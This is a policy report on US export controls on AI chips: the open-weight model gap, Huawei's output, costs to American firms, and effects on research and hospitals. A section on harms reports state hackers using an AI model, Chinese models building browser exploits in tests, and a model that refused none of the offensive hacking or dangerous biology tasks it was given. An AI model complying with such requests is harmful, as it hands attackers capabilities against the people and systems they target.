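*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a public closed model first reached an open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the comparison. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. The measured gap therefore depends partly on the comparison's timing in the release cycle.

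The average in Epoch AI's own index is less sensitive to timing. A four-month gap on that index equaled 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the research group METR on the length of tasks that models can finish in half of their attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. By that measure, closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could.

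The gap is wider in hacking. Barry's study for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts two slightly older Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two studies use different scales, so Barry's later figure of 6 to 7 months doesn't mean that the gap widened again over the summer.

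These measures leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that a laboratory may have reached a score privately long before it did so in public. Comparisons over several years are also difficult because, as *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains, each benchmark suits models from a particular era, so one fixed set of tests can't measure all models fairly.

Chinese developers have said that a lack of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek blamed the model's narrower knowledge of the world on less computing in training. A month later Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI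 could devote a huge amount to research.

Chip sellers have been more optimistic than AI developers. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. The developers' accounts are more believable because developers have to use the chips, though a shortage is also a convenient explanation for a company that is behind.

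### Why the gap is weak evidence about the controls

A small gap doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. With unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese laboratories might have caught up completely or taken the lead.

The difference in computing power alone would put Chinese laboratories roughly 6 to 21 months behind American ones. This assumes that American laboratories have seven times as much computing power, the ratio of 72 percent to 10 percent, and that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, as the estimates cited earlier imply. The lag would be about 21 months at the slowest rate and about 6 months at the fastest. The measured gaps in general ability are smaller, at three to four months.

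One possible reason is that American computing power is divided among several companies, which use much of it to serve customers. Another is that Chinese laboratories can read published research and distill American models, which chip controls do little to stop. Distillation also makes the gap a poor measure of independent ability, because a laboratory that learns from American models will tend to stay close behind them even if it has few chips. It would have more trouble getting ahead, since there would be no better model to copy.

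Chinese engineers have also found ways to do more with fewer chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* mentions processing many users' requests together and running different stages of a request on different machines. American companies can use the same techniques, so they don't necessarily reduce the American lead.

A large gap wouldn't prove that the controls worked either, because companies can fall behind for other reasons. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon designs its own AI chips and can buy Nvidia's freely.

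China's leading AI companies would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls, because they earn less. The top six earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. But the controls may be part of the reason for the low revenue, since a company that is short of chips can't serve as many paying customers.

DeepSeek's attempt to switch to Huawei chips is more direct evidence. The company tried to train its R2 model on them, and Huawei sent engineers to help. According to Epoch AI, they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also attributes a delay in DeepSeek's next model to Huawei's chips. So the shortage of American chips slowed at least one leading laboratory, but the damage was limited because DeepSeek still had American chips to go back to.

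### Huawei's output and the memory bottleneck

The Ascend 950DT, the most powerful AI chip Huawei planned to make in 2026, performs about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but reads memory about as fast. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because the average Nvidia chip is much more powerful, Huawei's share of the two companies' combined computing power is far smaller than its share of the chips.

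The main limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows how the company gets around the shortage:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Old Samsung stock, and stacks smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
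| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Half of the chips have no high-bandwidth memory, and about a third use foreign-made stacks of it. Huawei designed the 950PR to process prompts, which is mostly arithmetic, and saves its scarce fast memory for chips that generate text.

Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the December 2024 control took effect, enough for one or two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026, so the control is only now beginning to have its full effect, two years after BIS issued it.

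Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year, if it had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China supplied would raise Huawei's output to about 11 percent of Nvidia's, but the memory would cost more than $40 billion. Under optimistic assumptions about new Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most a fifth of what Nvidia would make in 2028.

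Huawei looks somewhat better by other measures. If its chips used Chinese memory, its 2028 output would have 3.2 percent of the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's, a measure that matters more for generating text. Huawei can also connect more chips into one system. It planned to ship an 8,192-chip system in late 2026, whereas Nvidia's fastest links join 72 chips. But data traveling between distant chips in Huawei's system has to share connections, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how much this slows the data down.

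The forecasts depend on Chinese memory makers, chiefly ChangXin (CXMT), which are only starting to make high-bandwidth memory. Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that none of them was yet producing it in volume, and that Huawei was shipping such memory without naming the source. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory may therefore be too high.

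The effect of the controls is easier to see in chips than in AI models, because it is clearer what would have happened without them. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, so Huawei used the best foreign parts when it could get them. Without the controls, it would presumably still be buying them, though it might not have got all the memory it wanted, because memory is scarce everywhere. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer, is reducing the memory specifications of its main chip for 2027.

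American and allied controls on chipmaking machines also limit China's processors. SMIC, China's leading foundry, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make its own until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

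### Whether the controls speed up substitution

Critics argue that the controls create a protected market for Huawei. When Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's best chips, they have to buy Chinese ones, and the revenue and feedback help Chinese designers improve their chips.

Shipment figures fit this argument. *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an article by the investment firm AdValorem, cites figures from the market researcher IDC, as reported by Reuters. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China, 86 percent more than a year earlier. Nvidia shipped 678,000, a drop of 44 percent, or about 530,000 chips, and its market share fell to 34 percent. Over the same period, shipments of AI chips other than graphics processors, nearly all from Huawei and three other Chinese companies, rose by about 450,000.

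These figures measure the number of chips, not their computing power. Almost no licensed H200s had reached China by July, so most of the Nvidia chips counted were probably weaker ones. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, also reports that Nvidia still led in the most demanding work, even though Chinese chips had a majority of the market.

One reason is software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Software is also where Huawei could benefit most if Chinese laboratories are forced to use its chips. Nvidia's software is good partly because the leading laboratories constantly use it for demanding work and report what breaks, and Chinese laboratories will do the same for Huawei if they have to use its chips. Hugging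 Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run popular models for users and are starting to be used for training.

Investors expect the November 2026 rule to help Chinese chipmakers. Shares in Huawei's suppliers and other Chinese chip companies rose sharply in the days before 1 December, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*.

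The chipmaker CXMT's revenue rose 613 percent in a year, but this is weaker evidence of the controls' effect than it looks. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents the company's results as a sign that tighter controls are making China more self-sufficient. CXMT's chief executive, however, credited new production capacity and higher prices during a worldwide memory shortage, which would have raised its revenue without any export controls.

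In response to the critics, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that the controls on chipmaking machines keep Huawei from making enough chips to meet demand. It also argues that Beijing would create demand for Huawei's chips anyway, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. Events in 2025 support the second argument. IFP recounts that after Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the chip, apparently to promote Chinese ones. Beijing caused those lost sales, though earlier American controls had given it a reason to distrust the supply.

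The ban on Nvidia's chips raises demand for Huawei's, while the controls on memory and chipmaking machines stop Huawei from meeting it. Chinese chipmakers can therefore gain market share even as China has less computing power than it would have without the controls. Relaxing only the controls on finished chips would reduce demand for Chinese substitutes, but it would also quickly give China a lot of computing power. McGuire estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

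### Costs to American companies

When Washington first required a license for the H20, Nvidia's revenue from the chip fell by $4 billion from one quarter to the next in mid-2025, and it sold none in China that quarter, according to Geopolitechs. Nvidia made up only part of the loss by selling about $650 million worth to a customer outside China. Its data center computing revenue fell 1 percent from the previous quarter but was 50 percent higher than a year earlier.

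A lost sale to China costs Nvidia less when other customers are waiting. CNAS (2026) found in May that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, so Nvidia can use the factory capacity freed from Chinese orders to make chips for other customers. The H20s already in its warehouses in 2025 were harder to redirect because Nvidia had designed them for China. Nvidia could lose more in the long term if Chinese developers get used to Huawei's software and don't come back.

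China can also retaliate against companies that don't make chips. It cut off shipments of rare earth minerals and magnets, which many American manufacturers need. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that resuming Nvidia's sales was necessary to restart those shipments.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with other American suppliers. The affected companies together lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell relative to the others. They were more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones that BIS hadn't targeted, and there was no evidence that they moved the business home or to friendly countries.

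The $130 billion reflects what investors expected at the time, not money the companies later failed to earn. The study also predates the 2026 chip shortage, when lost customers became easier to replace.

When export controls target named Chinese companies, researchers can compare those companies with unaffected ones. A blanket control such as the October 2022 chip rule leaves no such comparison group inside China, so its effects are harder to measure, even though it affects many more people.

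### Whether the harms have fallen

The purchase records described earlier show that the Chinese military kept seeking Nvidia chips, but they don't show how much a shortage has held back its systems. A unit that only wants to run a published model needs a few servers, which Huawei can supply.

Cyber operations have become more automated since the controls began. The Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 used an American model over the internet, so controls on chips sent to China could not have prevented it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen sells cyber defense to governments and is relaying others' reports, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

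The British and American governments tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models finished six or seven times in ten. By November, another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in an Epoch AI test, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

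The controls have not achieved one of the government's aims, which was to keep dangerous hacking abilities out of reach. Another aim was to stay ahead, and a lead of six or seven months in cyber ability is useful for that. It gives defenders with access to the best American models that long to find and repair flaws before attackers can download a model of similar ability. But defenders benefit only if they install the repairs in time, and the Firefox test shows how an attacker can exploit the delay before a repair is installed.

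A lead in AI is least useful once a capable model is public. GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies warned about AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted the warning to mean that the agencies believed these abilities could no longer be limited to well-meaning users.

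The controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. A company with too few chips to serve customers around the world can still win users by letting others run its model on their own hardware. Hugging Face links the changes in China's chip supply to the recent boom in open models. But companies also publish weights to attract developers or undercut rivals, and Amazon published the weights of Ergo even though the controls had not left it short of chips.

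## Effects on scientific research

A university department has fewer ways around a chip control than Alibaba or ByteDance. It rarely has a foreign subsidiary that can rent chips, and it usually buys equipment through public tenders. Reuters reviewed such tenders in September 2022, shortly after the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell the A100 to China. According to Cyprus Mail's *Banned US AI chips in high demand at Chinese state institutes* (2022), a school at Jinan University in Guangdong had bought eight A100s the month before for almost $100,000. Lesser-known institutes backed by provincial and city governments were also buying them.

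Chinese universities still buy restricted chips, but apparently at higher prices. The 56 chips that C4ADS found in purchase records from July 2025 to January 2026 cost about $30,000 each, compared with about $12,500 each for Jinan's. Newer models may account for some of the difference. Suppliers bundled the later chips into multimillion-dollar contracts and sold them through companies without credentials, so laboratories may also have trouble getting repairs.

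### How a control reaches a laboratory

The chip rule deprives scientists who don't buy smuggled chips of the hardware that academics in their field use most. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) counted the chips named in papers at leading conferences on language processing. Nvidia's V100 was the most common from 2020 to 2022, and the A100 has been the most common since 2023.

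The version of the V100 in those papers has a TPP of about 1,800. 3A090 covers a chip with that score only if its performance density is at least 3.2. The V100's is about 2.2, so it isn't covered, but the A100 is. The A100 does 2.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the V100, and its larger version has five times as much memory. A server with eight of the larger A100s can run the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example at one byte per weight. Eight V100s have 128 gigabytes in total, which is too little to load it.

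A Chinese university can also rent chips abroad. The license requirement of November 2026 applies above 12 million TPP, and a group that rented 32 A100s would use 1.3 percent of that amount. Morrison Foerster summarizes the requirement as covering computing for "companies", which may not include a public university. The law therefore leaves most research groups free to rent, but they can't use a data center that turns away all Chinese customers. If fewer data centers accept universities, they will probably pay more.

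Controls on models can affect scientists inside the United States. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models covered foreign nationals in the country. A foreign researcher at an American university therefore could not have used the models even if Anthropic had suspended access more narrowly.

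Limits on deemed exports could do more lasting harm to American laboratories, which employ many foreign graduate students. BIS has largely avoided such limits for chips. ArentFox Schiff noted in 2022 that the first chip control did not apply to deemed exports, and the government's eCFR website shows that the version in force in June 2026 kept that exclusion. A Chinese doctoral student in California could learn how an AI chip works, or use the laboratory's H100s, without the university needing a license under the chip rules.

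BIS is stricter about some other technologies. A university may need a license to share certain unpublished know-how about quantum computers or the newest type of transistor with citizens of China and other countries in groups D:1 and D:5. BIS made some allowance for people already employed on 6 September 2024.

### The exemption for published research

The Export Administration Regulations don't apply to published information or to the results of "fundamental research". The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers haven't accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* says much academic research qualifies,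 even if no journal accepts the paper.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also allows American scientists to send unpublished work to foreign co-authors, journal editors and conference organizers if they aim to publish it. BIS still listed the exemptions in August 2026, and Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in November does not mention them.

The exemption covers technology and software but not goods. An American chemist can write a paper with a colleague at a Chinese university on the Entity List, but generally needs a license to send that colleague an American instrument. The exemption also covers what a project produces, not the controlled material a laboratory receives to carry it out. If a chip company gives a university confidential design files, a professor's plan to publish doesn't exempt them.

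If a researcher agrees to keep results secret, or lets a sponsor suppress them, those results lose their exemption from export controls for as long as the restriction lasts. A sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, without ending the exemption.

If model weights count as technology or software, a university can keep a model outside the EAR by publishing it, but the same model is subject to the EAR if the university withholds it because it seems dangerous. This difference matters less now that BIS has removed its control list entry for weights, but the older controls on particular users and uses would still apply to the withheld model.

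### Institutions that refuse more than the law requires

Universities have reason to refuse even harmless collaborations, because they can lose federal money by misreading these rules but are rarely penalized for refusing. Publishers have a similar reason for caution. In May 2019, soon after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, the engineering society IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It dropped the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

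Other government lists encourage the same caution. Under section 1286 of a defense law, the Pentagon keeps a list of foreign institutions it considers a risk to American research. The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears* reports that the list names more than 100 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Since October 2025, the Pentagon has been unable to fund fundamental research that involves any of them.

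This rule does not ban chip sales or stop Americans from using other funding to write papers with these institutions. But according to the compliance data company Kharon, the Pentagon has warned researchers that working with anyone affiliated with a listed institution is a "compliance risk" that may affect their eligibility for federal funding. A cautious administrator could take that as advice to avoid everyone at Fudan, including its medical researchers.

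Scientists at some sanctioned Russian institutions could not attend conferences or publish in leading journals under their affiliation, according to T-invariant, an outlet that covers Russian science. Financial sanctions often ban more kinds of dealings than export controls, so some of these exclusions may have been legally required. The total loss of research is hard to measure in any of these cases because no one records the joint papers that researchers decide not to write.

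### Collaboration fell before the chip rule

The number of papers with authors in both the United States and China began to fall in 2019, before the pandemic, according to *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022). Collaboration between China and the European Union fell less. *A half-century of global collaboration in science and the 'Shrinking World'* (2022), which measures how strongly countries' scientists are connected, found that US-China ties began to weaken in most disciplines at about the same time. Comparing only the years before and after the October 2022 chip rule would therefore make the rule appear to have caused a decline that began three years earlier.

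Several American policies overlap in this period:

| Policy | Start | Effect on researchers |
|---|---|---|
| China Initiative | 2018 (ended 2022) | Justice Department investigations of people with ties to China |
| Visa proclamation | 2020 | Bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military-civil fusion |
| Entity listing | Varies by university | Restricts goods and unpublished technology sent to the university |
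| Chip rule | October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips sent to any buyer in China |
| Section 1286 funding ban | October 2025 | Ends Pentagon funding for work with listed institutions |

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of the China Initiative by comparing Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans with others who had worked with Europeans. The average quality of the first group's papers and co-authors fell relative to the second's. This comparison removes the effects of anything that hit all Chinese scientists equally, but it does not remove the effects of visa limits and Entity listings, which also fall hardest on people with American partners.

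American scientists' research also suffered. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, examined the publications of more than 102,000 life scientists. Those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive relative to those who had worked with other foreigners, especially when the study took citations into account. The decline was largest in fields with more federal health funding and more US-China collaboration. The data run to 2020, so they include the first year of the pandemic but none of the chip controls.

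*Building a Wall Around Science* found from CVs and publication records that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 15 percent less likely to attend an American PhD program between 2016 and 2019. The figure doesn't separate students the United States refused from those who chose to go elsewhere.

Evidence on the effects of Entity listings is weaker. *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* (Lu and Xiao, 2025) covers 361,573 papers from seven Chinese universities with close ties to the defense industry. The universities' work with American partners grew from 2007 to 2019 and then fell. Their work with other Chinese institutions and other countries kept growing until 2023, so the pandemic alone is unlikely to explain the fall. But Lu and Xiao did not compare these universities with unlisted ones or estimate how much of the fall the listings caused.

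The timing is also a problem for the study's explanation. The study dates the listing of two universities in Harbin to May 2019, but BIS announced it in May 2020, after the decline had begun. Two of the other universities had been on the list since 2001, and their American collaborations grew for years afterwards. The study's total of 203,112 papers that the seven universities led with American partners also looks wrong, because it would be about four-fifths of all the papers they led.

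### Research topics and software since 2022

China publishes more AI papers than any other country, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). The SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that nine of the ten institutions that published the most English-language chip research from 2018 to 2023 were Chinese. Most of that period was before the chip rule, and the totals don't show what Chinese scientists would have published with better hardware.

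To see whether research topics had changed, Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms related to saving computing power, such as compressing models or running them on phones. After October 2022, the number of such papers from China rose relative to the number from the United States.

However, they compared numbers of papers rather than shares. Suppose China and the United States each publish 1,000 AI papers, 100 of them on efficiency. If China's total then triples and the American total grows by half, China will publish 150 more efficiency papers than the United States, even though efficiency still accounts for a tenth of each country's papers. Some of the search terms also describe techniques that spread worldwide with large language models.

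The same study examined GitHub, where developers share software and copy projects. Around the time of four American policy changes, weekly copying of software related to language models rose by an average of 0.143 copies per project in the series associated with China, and by 0.012 in the American series. Jin and colleagues did not know which country the developers were in, so they used the time of day, counting anything in 18 of the 24 hours as Chinese. If the times are in Coordinated Universal Time, as in GitHub's public data, the Chinese series includes most of Europe's working day.

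One of the four policy changes was the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidizes American chip production. The week before another, the October 2022 rule, overlapped with a Chinese national holiday, so copying would probably have risen afterwards even without the rule. Jin and colleagues also compared the results with unrelated software, which should remove some of the holiday effect, but the figures above don't include that adjustment. They describe the pattern only as consistent with a response to the controls.

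### Shortages at universities elsewhere

Universities lack computing power even where they can buy any chip they can afford. Few papers at the language conferences reported using more than 32 chips. The training run described at the beginning would take about 290 years on 32 A100s, so a university group can't train the largest models, whether it is in Chicago or Shanghai. The controls make a bigger difference to smaller projects that may need only one or two good servers, such as running a large open-weight model or repeating another laboratory's experiment.

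Comparing the hardware that Chinese and American researchers report would give a rough idea of that difference at best. Only about half of the papers at two of the conferences named their chip model, and fewer than a third did at another. Chinese authors also have a reason not to mention a restricted chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that Chinese owners became more secretive about their machines after earlier announcements led to US restrictions. Still, several papers by researchers in China report using H100s, mostly in small numbers, according to a Telegraph report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Despite U.S. sanctions, researchers in China can still access high-end Nvidia GPUs*.

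Universities in Brazil, Malaysia and the three other countries added in November 2026 now have to find the money and wait for a license. A delay of a few months can take up much of a short research grant, though it may matter little to a permanent computing center.

### Whether the loss is intended

Defenders of the controls can reply that they are partly meant to slow Chinese research on large models. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. University research can contribute to those models, and some Chinese universities also work for the military.

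This reply is reasonable for research on large models, especially at institutions with defense contracts. It doesn't justify the burden on a medical imaging group that needs eight A100s. BIS could in principle exempt some kinds of research, as it did recommender systems, though such an exemption would be just as hard to enforce. The reply also doesn't cover losses to American scientists, whom the controls are supposed to protect.

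The controls could also weaken their own effect by pushing Chinese researchers to use chips more efficiently. If these researchers find ways to train good models with fewer chips, each smuggled or Chinese-made chip becomes more useful.

### A study that could isolate the chip rule

Of these studies, only Jin and colleagues' examines the chip controls themselves, and it can't easily separate the controls' effects from those of the boom in language models, because OpenAI released ChatGPT about eight weeks after the first chip rule.

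University tenders offer a better comparison. Some Chinese universities received A100s in the first half of 2022, while others probably had orders pending when Washington stopped the sales. Researchers could calculate:

effect = change in research at universities that missed their chips − change at universities that got them

Both groups faced the same national visa policies and the same AI boom, so a later difference between them would more plausibly come from the chips. The study should leave out universities on the Entity List and check that the two groups were developing similarly before 2022. It should also look separately at theoretical papers, which need no AI chips. If the groups diverged there too, they probably differed in some other way.

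The effect might appear late, because universities could still buy the A800 until October 2023. Smuggled and rented chips would make the effect look smaller. The comparison would also miss the effect of a nationwide shortage, since a university that received eight A100s in 2022 would still have trouble buying more.

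## Effects on health care, aid and poorer countries

In its January 2026 rule on H200 sales, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated only the paperwork burden of licensing, not its effects on hospitals, patients or anyone else abroad. BIS expected about 100 extra license applications a year to take exporters 28.3 hours in total, although its figure of 29.7 minutes per application would give almost 50 hours.

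The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue export control rules without proposing them first, so it doesn't have to follow the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which makes agencies study the effects on small businesses. A 2025 executive order tells agencies to repeal ten regulations for each new one, but it exempts rules whose main direct benefit is national security. The National Foreign Trade Council, an American business group, complained that BIS appeared to have developed the Diffusion Rule "outside of standard rulemaking procedures".

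However, ending the exemptions probably wouldn't produce an estimate of harm to foreign patients. The Regulatory Flexibility Act protects small American organizations. Under the White House's 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, agencies should focus on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. In 2023, a company reminded the Bureau of Industry and Security of its legal duty to study the effects of its controls, quoting provisions on the American economy and American technological leadership.

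The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recorded that BIS analyzed the costs and benefits of its rule on connected vehicles, which rests on a different law from the chip rules. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 audit, mentions medical devices and diagnosis among the uses of chips. But it examined how BIS made the chip rules and how companies complied with them, so it didn't measure effects on civilians.

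The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2023 that it had chosen focused controls to avoid impairing "trade for civil applications". Outsiders can't easily check how well this worked for hospitals, because the law generally requires BIS to keep license applications confidential. The public therefore can't count how many hospitals applied, were refused or gave up.

### How researchers assess economic sanctions

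Researchers have studied the effects of economic sanctions on civilians for decades. A 2004 handbook for the UN's humanitarian office instructed assessors to record conditions such as health, nutrition and water supply before sanctions begin, then track changes and look for causes other than the sanctions.

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot compared death rates across 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. They estimated that sanctions imposed by individual countries or blocs caused about 564,000 deaths a year, but found no clear effect from UN sanctions. The main difficulty is separating deaths caused by sanctions from deaths caused by the wars and economic crises that often precede sanctions. Statistical adjustments reduce this problem but may not remove it entirely.

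Data on the harm from sanctions can also be false. A 1999 UNICEF survey indicated that child mortality in most of Iraq had more than doubled under UN sanctions, but later surveys found no such increase. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that the Iraqi government had manipulated the UNICEF results. A government under sanctions has a reason to exaggerate the harm, and the governments imposing them have a reason to ignore it.

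Most sanctions programs now exempt some humanitarian trade. A US law from 2000 generally keeps the president from including food, medicine and medical devices in new unilateral sanctions. UN Security Council Resolution 2664, adopted in December 2022, exempts humanitarian aid from UN asset freezes. It covers the money, goods and services that UN agencies and many aid groups need.

These exemptions don't work if banks and suppliers refuse lawful business anyway, a practice researchers call over-compliance. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that Iranian patients with a rare skin disease had lost access to imported dressings, although US law exempted medical goods. A 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad had trouble with banks, though money-laundering rules were also a cause.

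The UN has a special rapporteur on unilateral coercive measures, its term for sanctions that the Security Council hasn't approved. Alena Douhan, who took the post in 2020, visited Iran in 2022 and also found that fear of penalties kept medicine from patients. Her reports contain many accounts from officials, doctors and aid groups, but a visit of under two weeks can't establish how much of a shortage is due to sanctions. Western countries opposed creating the post and dispute its premise that such sanctions are generally unlawful.

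### Which of these methods and exemptions suit chips

An exemption for medicine is fairly easy to apply because a customs officer can recognize insulin, and insulin has few military uses. An exemption for chips would be harder to apply because a hospital and a weapons laboratory can use the same H100. The American exemption for medical devices doesn't cover goods on the Commerce Control List, so an advanced chip wouldn't qualify even if a hospital ordered it. UN Security Council Resolution 2664 doesn't help either, because its exemption applies to UN asset freezes, not chip license requirements.

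The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a license exception for humanitarian donations, such as food, clothing and hospital supplies, but in 2023 it was not among those BIS allowed for advanced chips. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes three exceptions that BIS created for chips and chipmaking equipment in 2023 and 2024. None depends on medical use, although BIS officials cited an older exception for farm products going to Cuba as a precedent. BIS named two exemptions in the summary of its November 2026 rule, one for recommender systems and one for companies with an American headquarters or parent.

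Hospitals can get medical machines with built-in chips, such as DNA sequencers, more easily than servers with the same chips. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that ECCN 4A090 covers only general-purpose computers, and that the bureau doesn't classify DNA sequencers as computers. Exporters should classify a sequencer without regard to whether it contains a controlled chip.

The methods used to study over-compliance would also work well for chip controls. Researchers could ask hospitals and suppliers about refused orders, prices and delays, and compare the answers with what the law required. Comparing national death rates would be much less useful, because chips affect health mainly through tools that many hospitals don't yet use. Any effect on death rates would be tiny next to the effects of wars, epidemics and health budgets.

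### One hospital server in five countries

A locally owned hospital could run a large model on its own premises with a server containing eight H200s. The export rules for that server depend heavily on where the hospital is.

| Hospital's location | License needed for the chips? | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | No | – |
| Brazil | Yes, since November 2026 | Considers Brazil's own export controls, among other things |
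| China | Yes | Case by case, if the chips ship from the United States and the seller meets the H200 conditions |
| Haiti | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Iran | Yes, and Treasury sanctions also apply | Presumption of denial |

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes. Haiti, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo have been among them for years, mainly because of armed conflict. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its policy for buyers in China and Macau but kept the presumption of denial for the other embargoed countries, so on paper a Chinese hospital has a better chance of getting an H200 than a Haitian one.

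This probably affects very few patients, because the eight chips alone would cost about $240,000 and the server would need around ten kilowatts of reliable power. But the only apparent benefit to the United States of refusing a hospital in Port-au-Prince is preventing possible resale of the chips. BIS could still grant the license. For somewhat weaker data center chips, the seller could also use the Notified Advanced Computing exception, under which BIS answers within 25 days, according to GAO. BIS received only 66 such notifications in about the first year.

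### Iran, Cuba and Syria

The United States still has broad embargoes on Iran and Cuba. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires applicants for H200 licenses to list remote users from either country, but not users from Syria.

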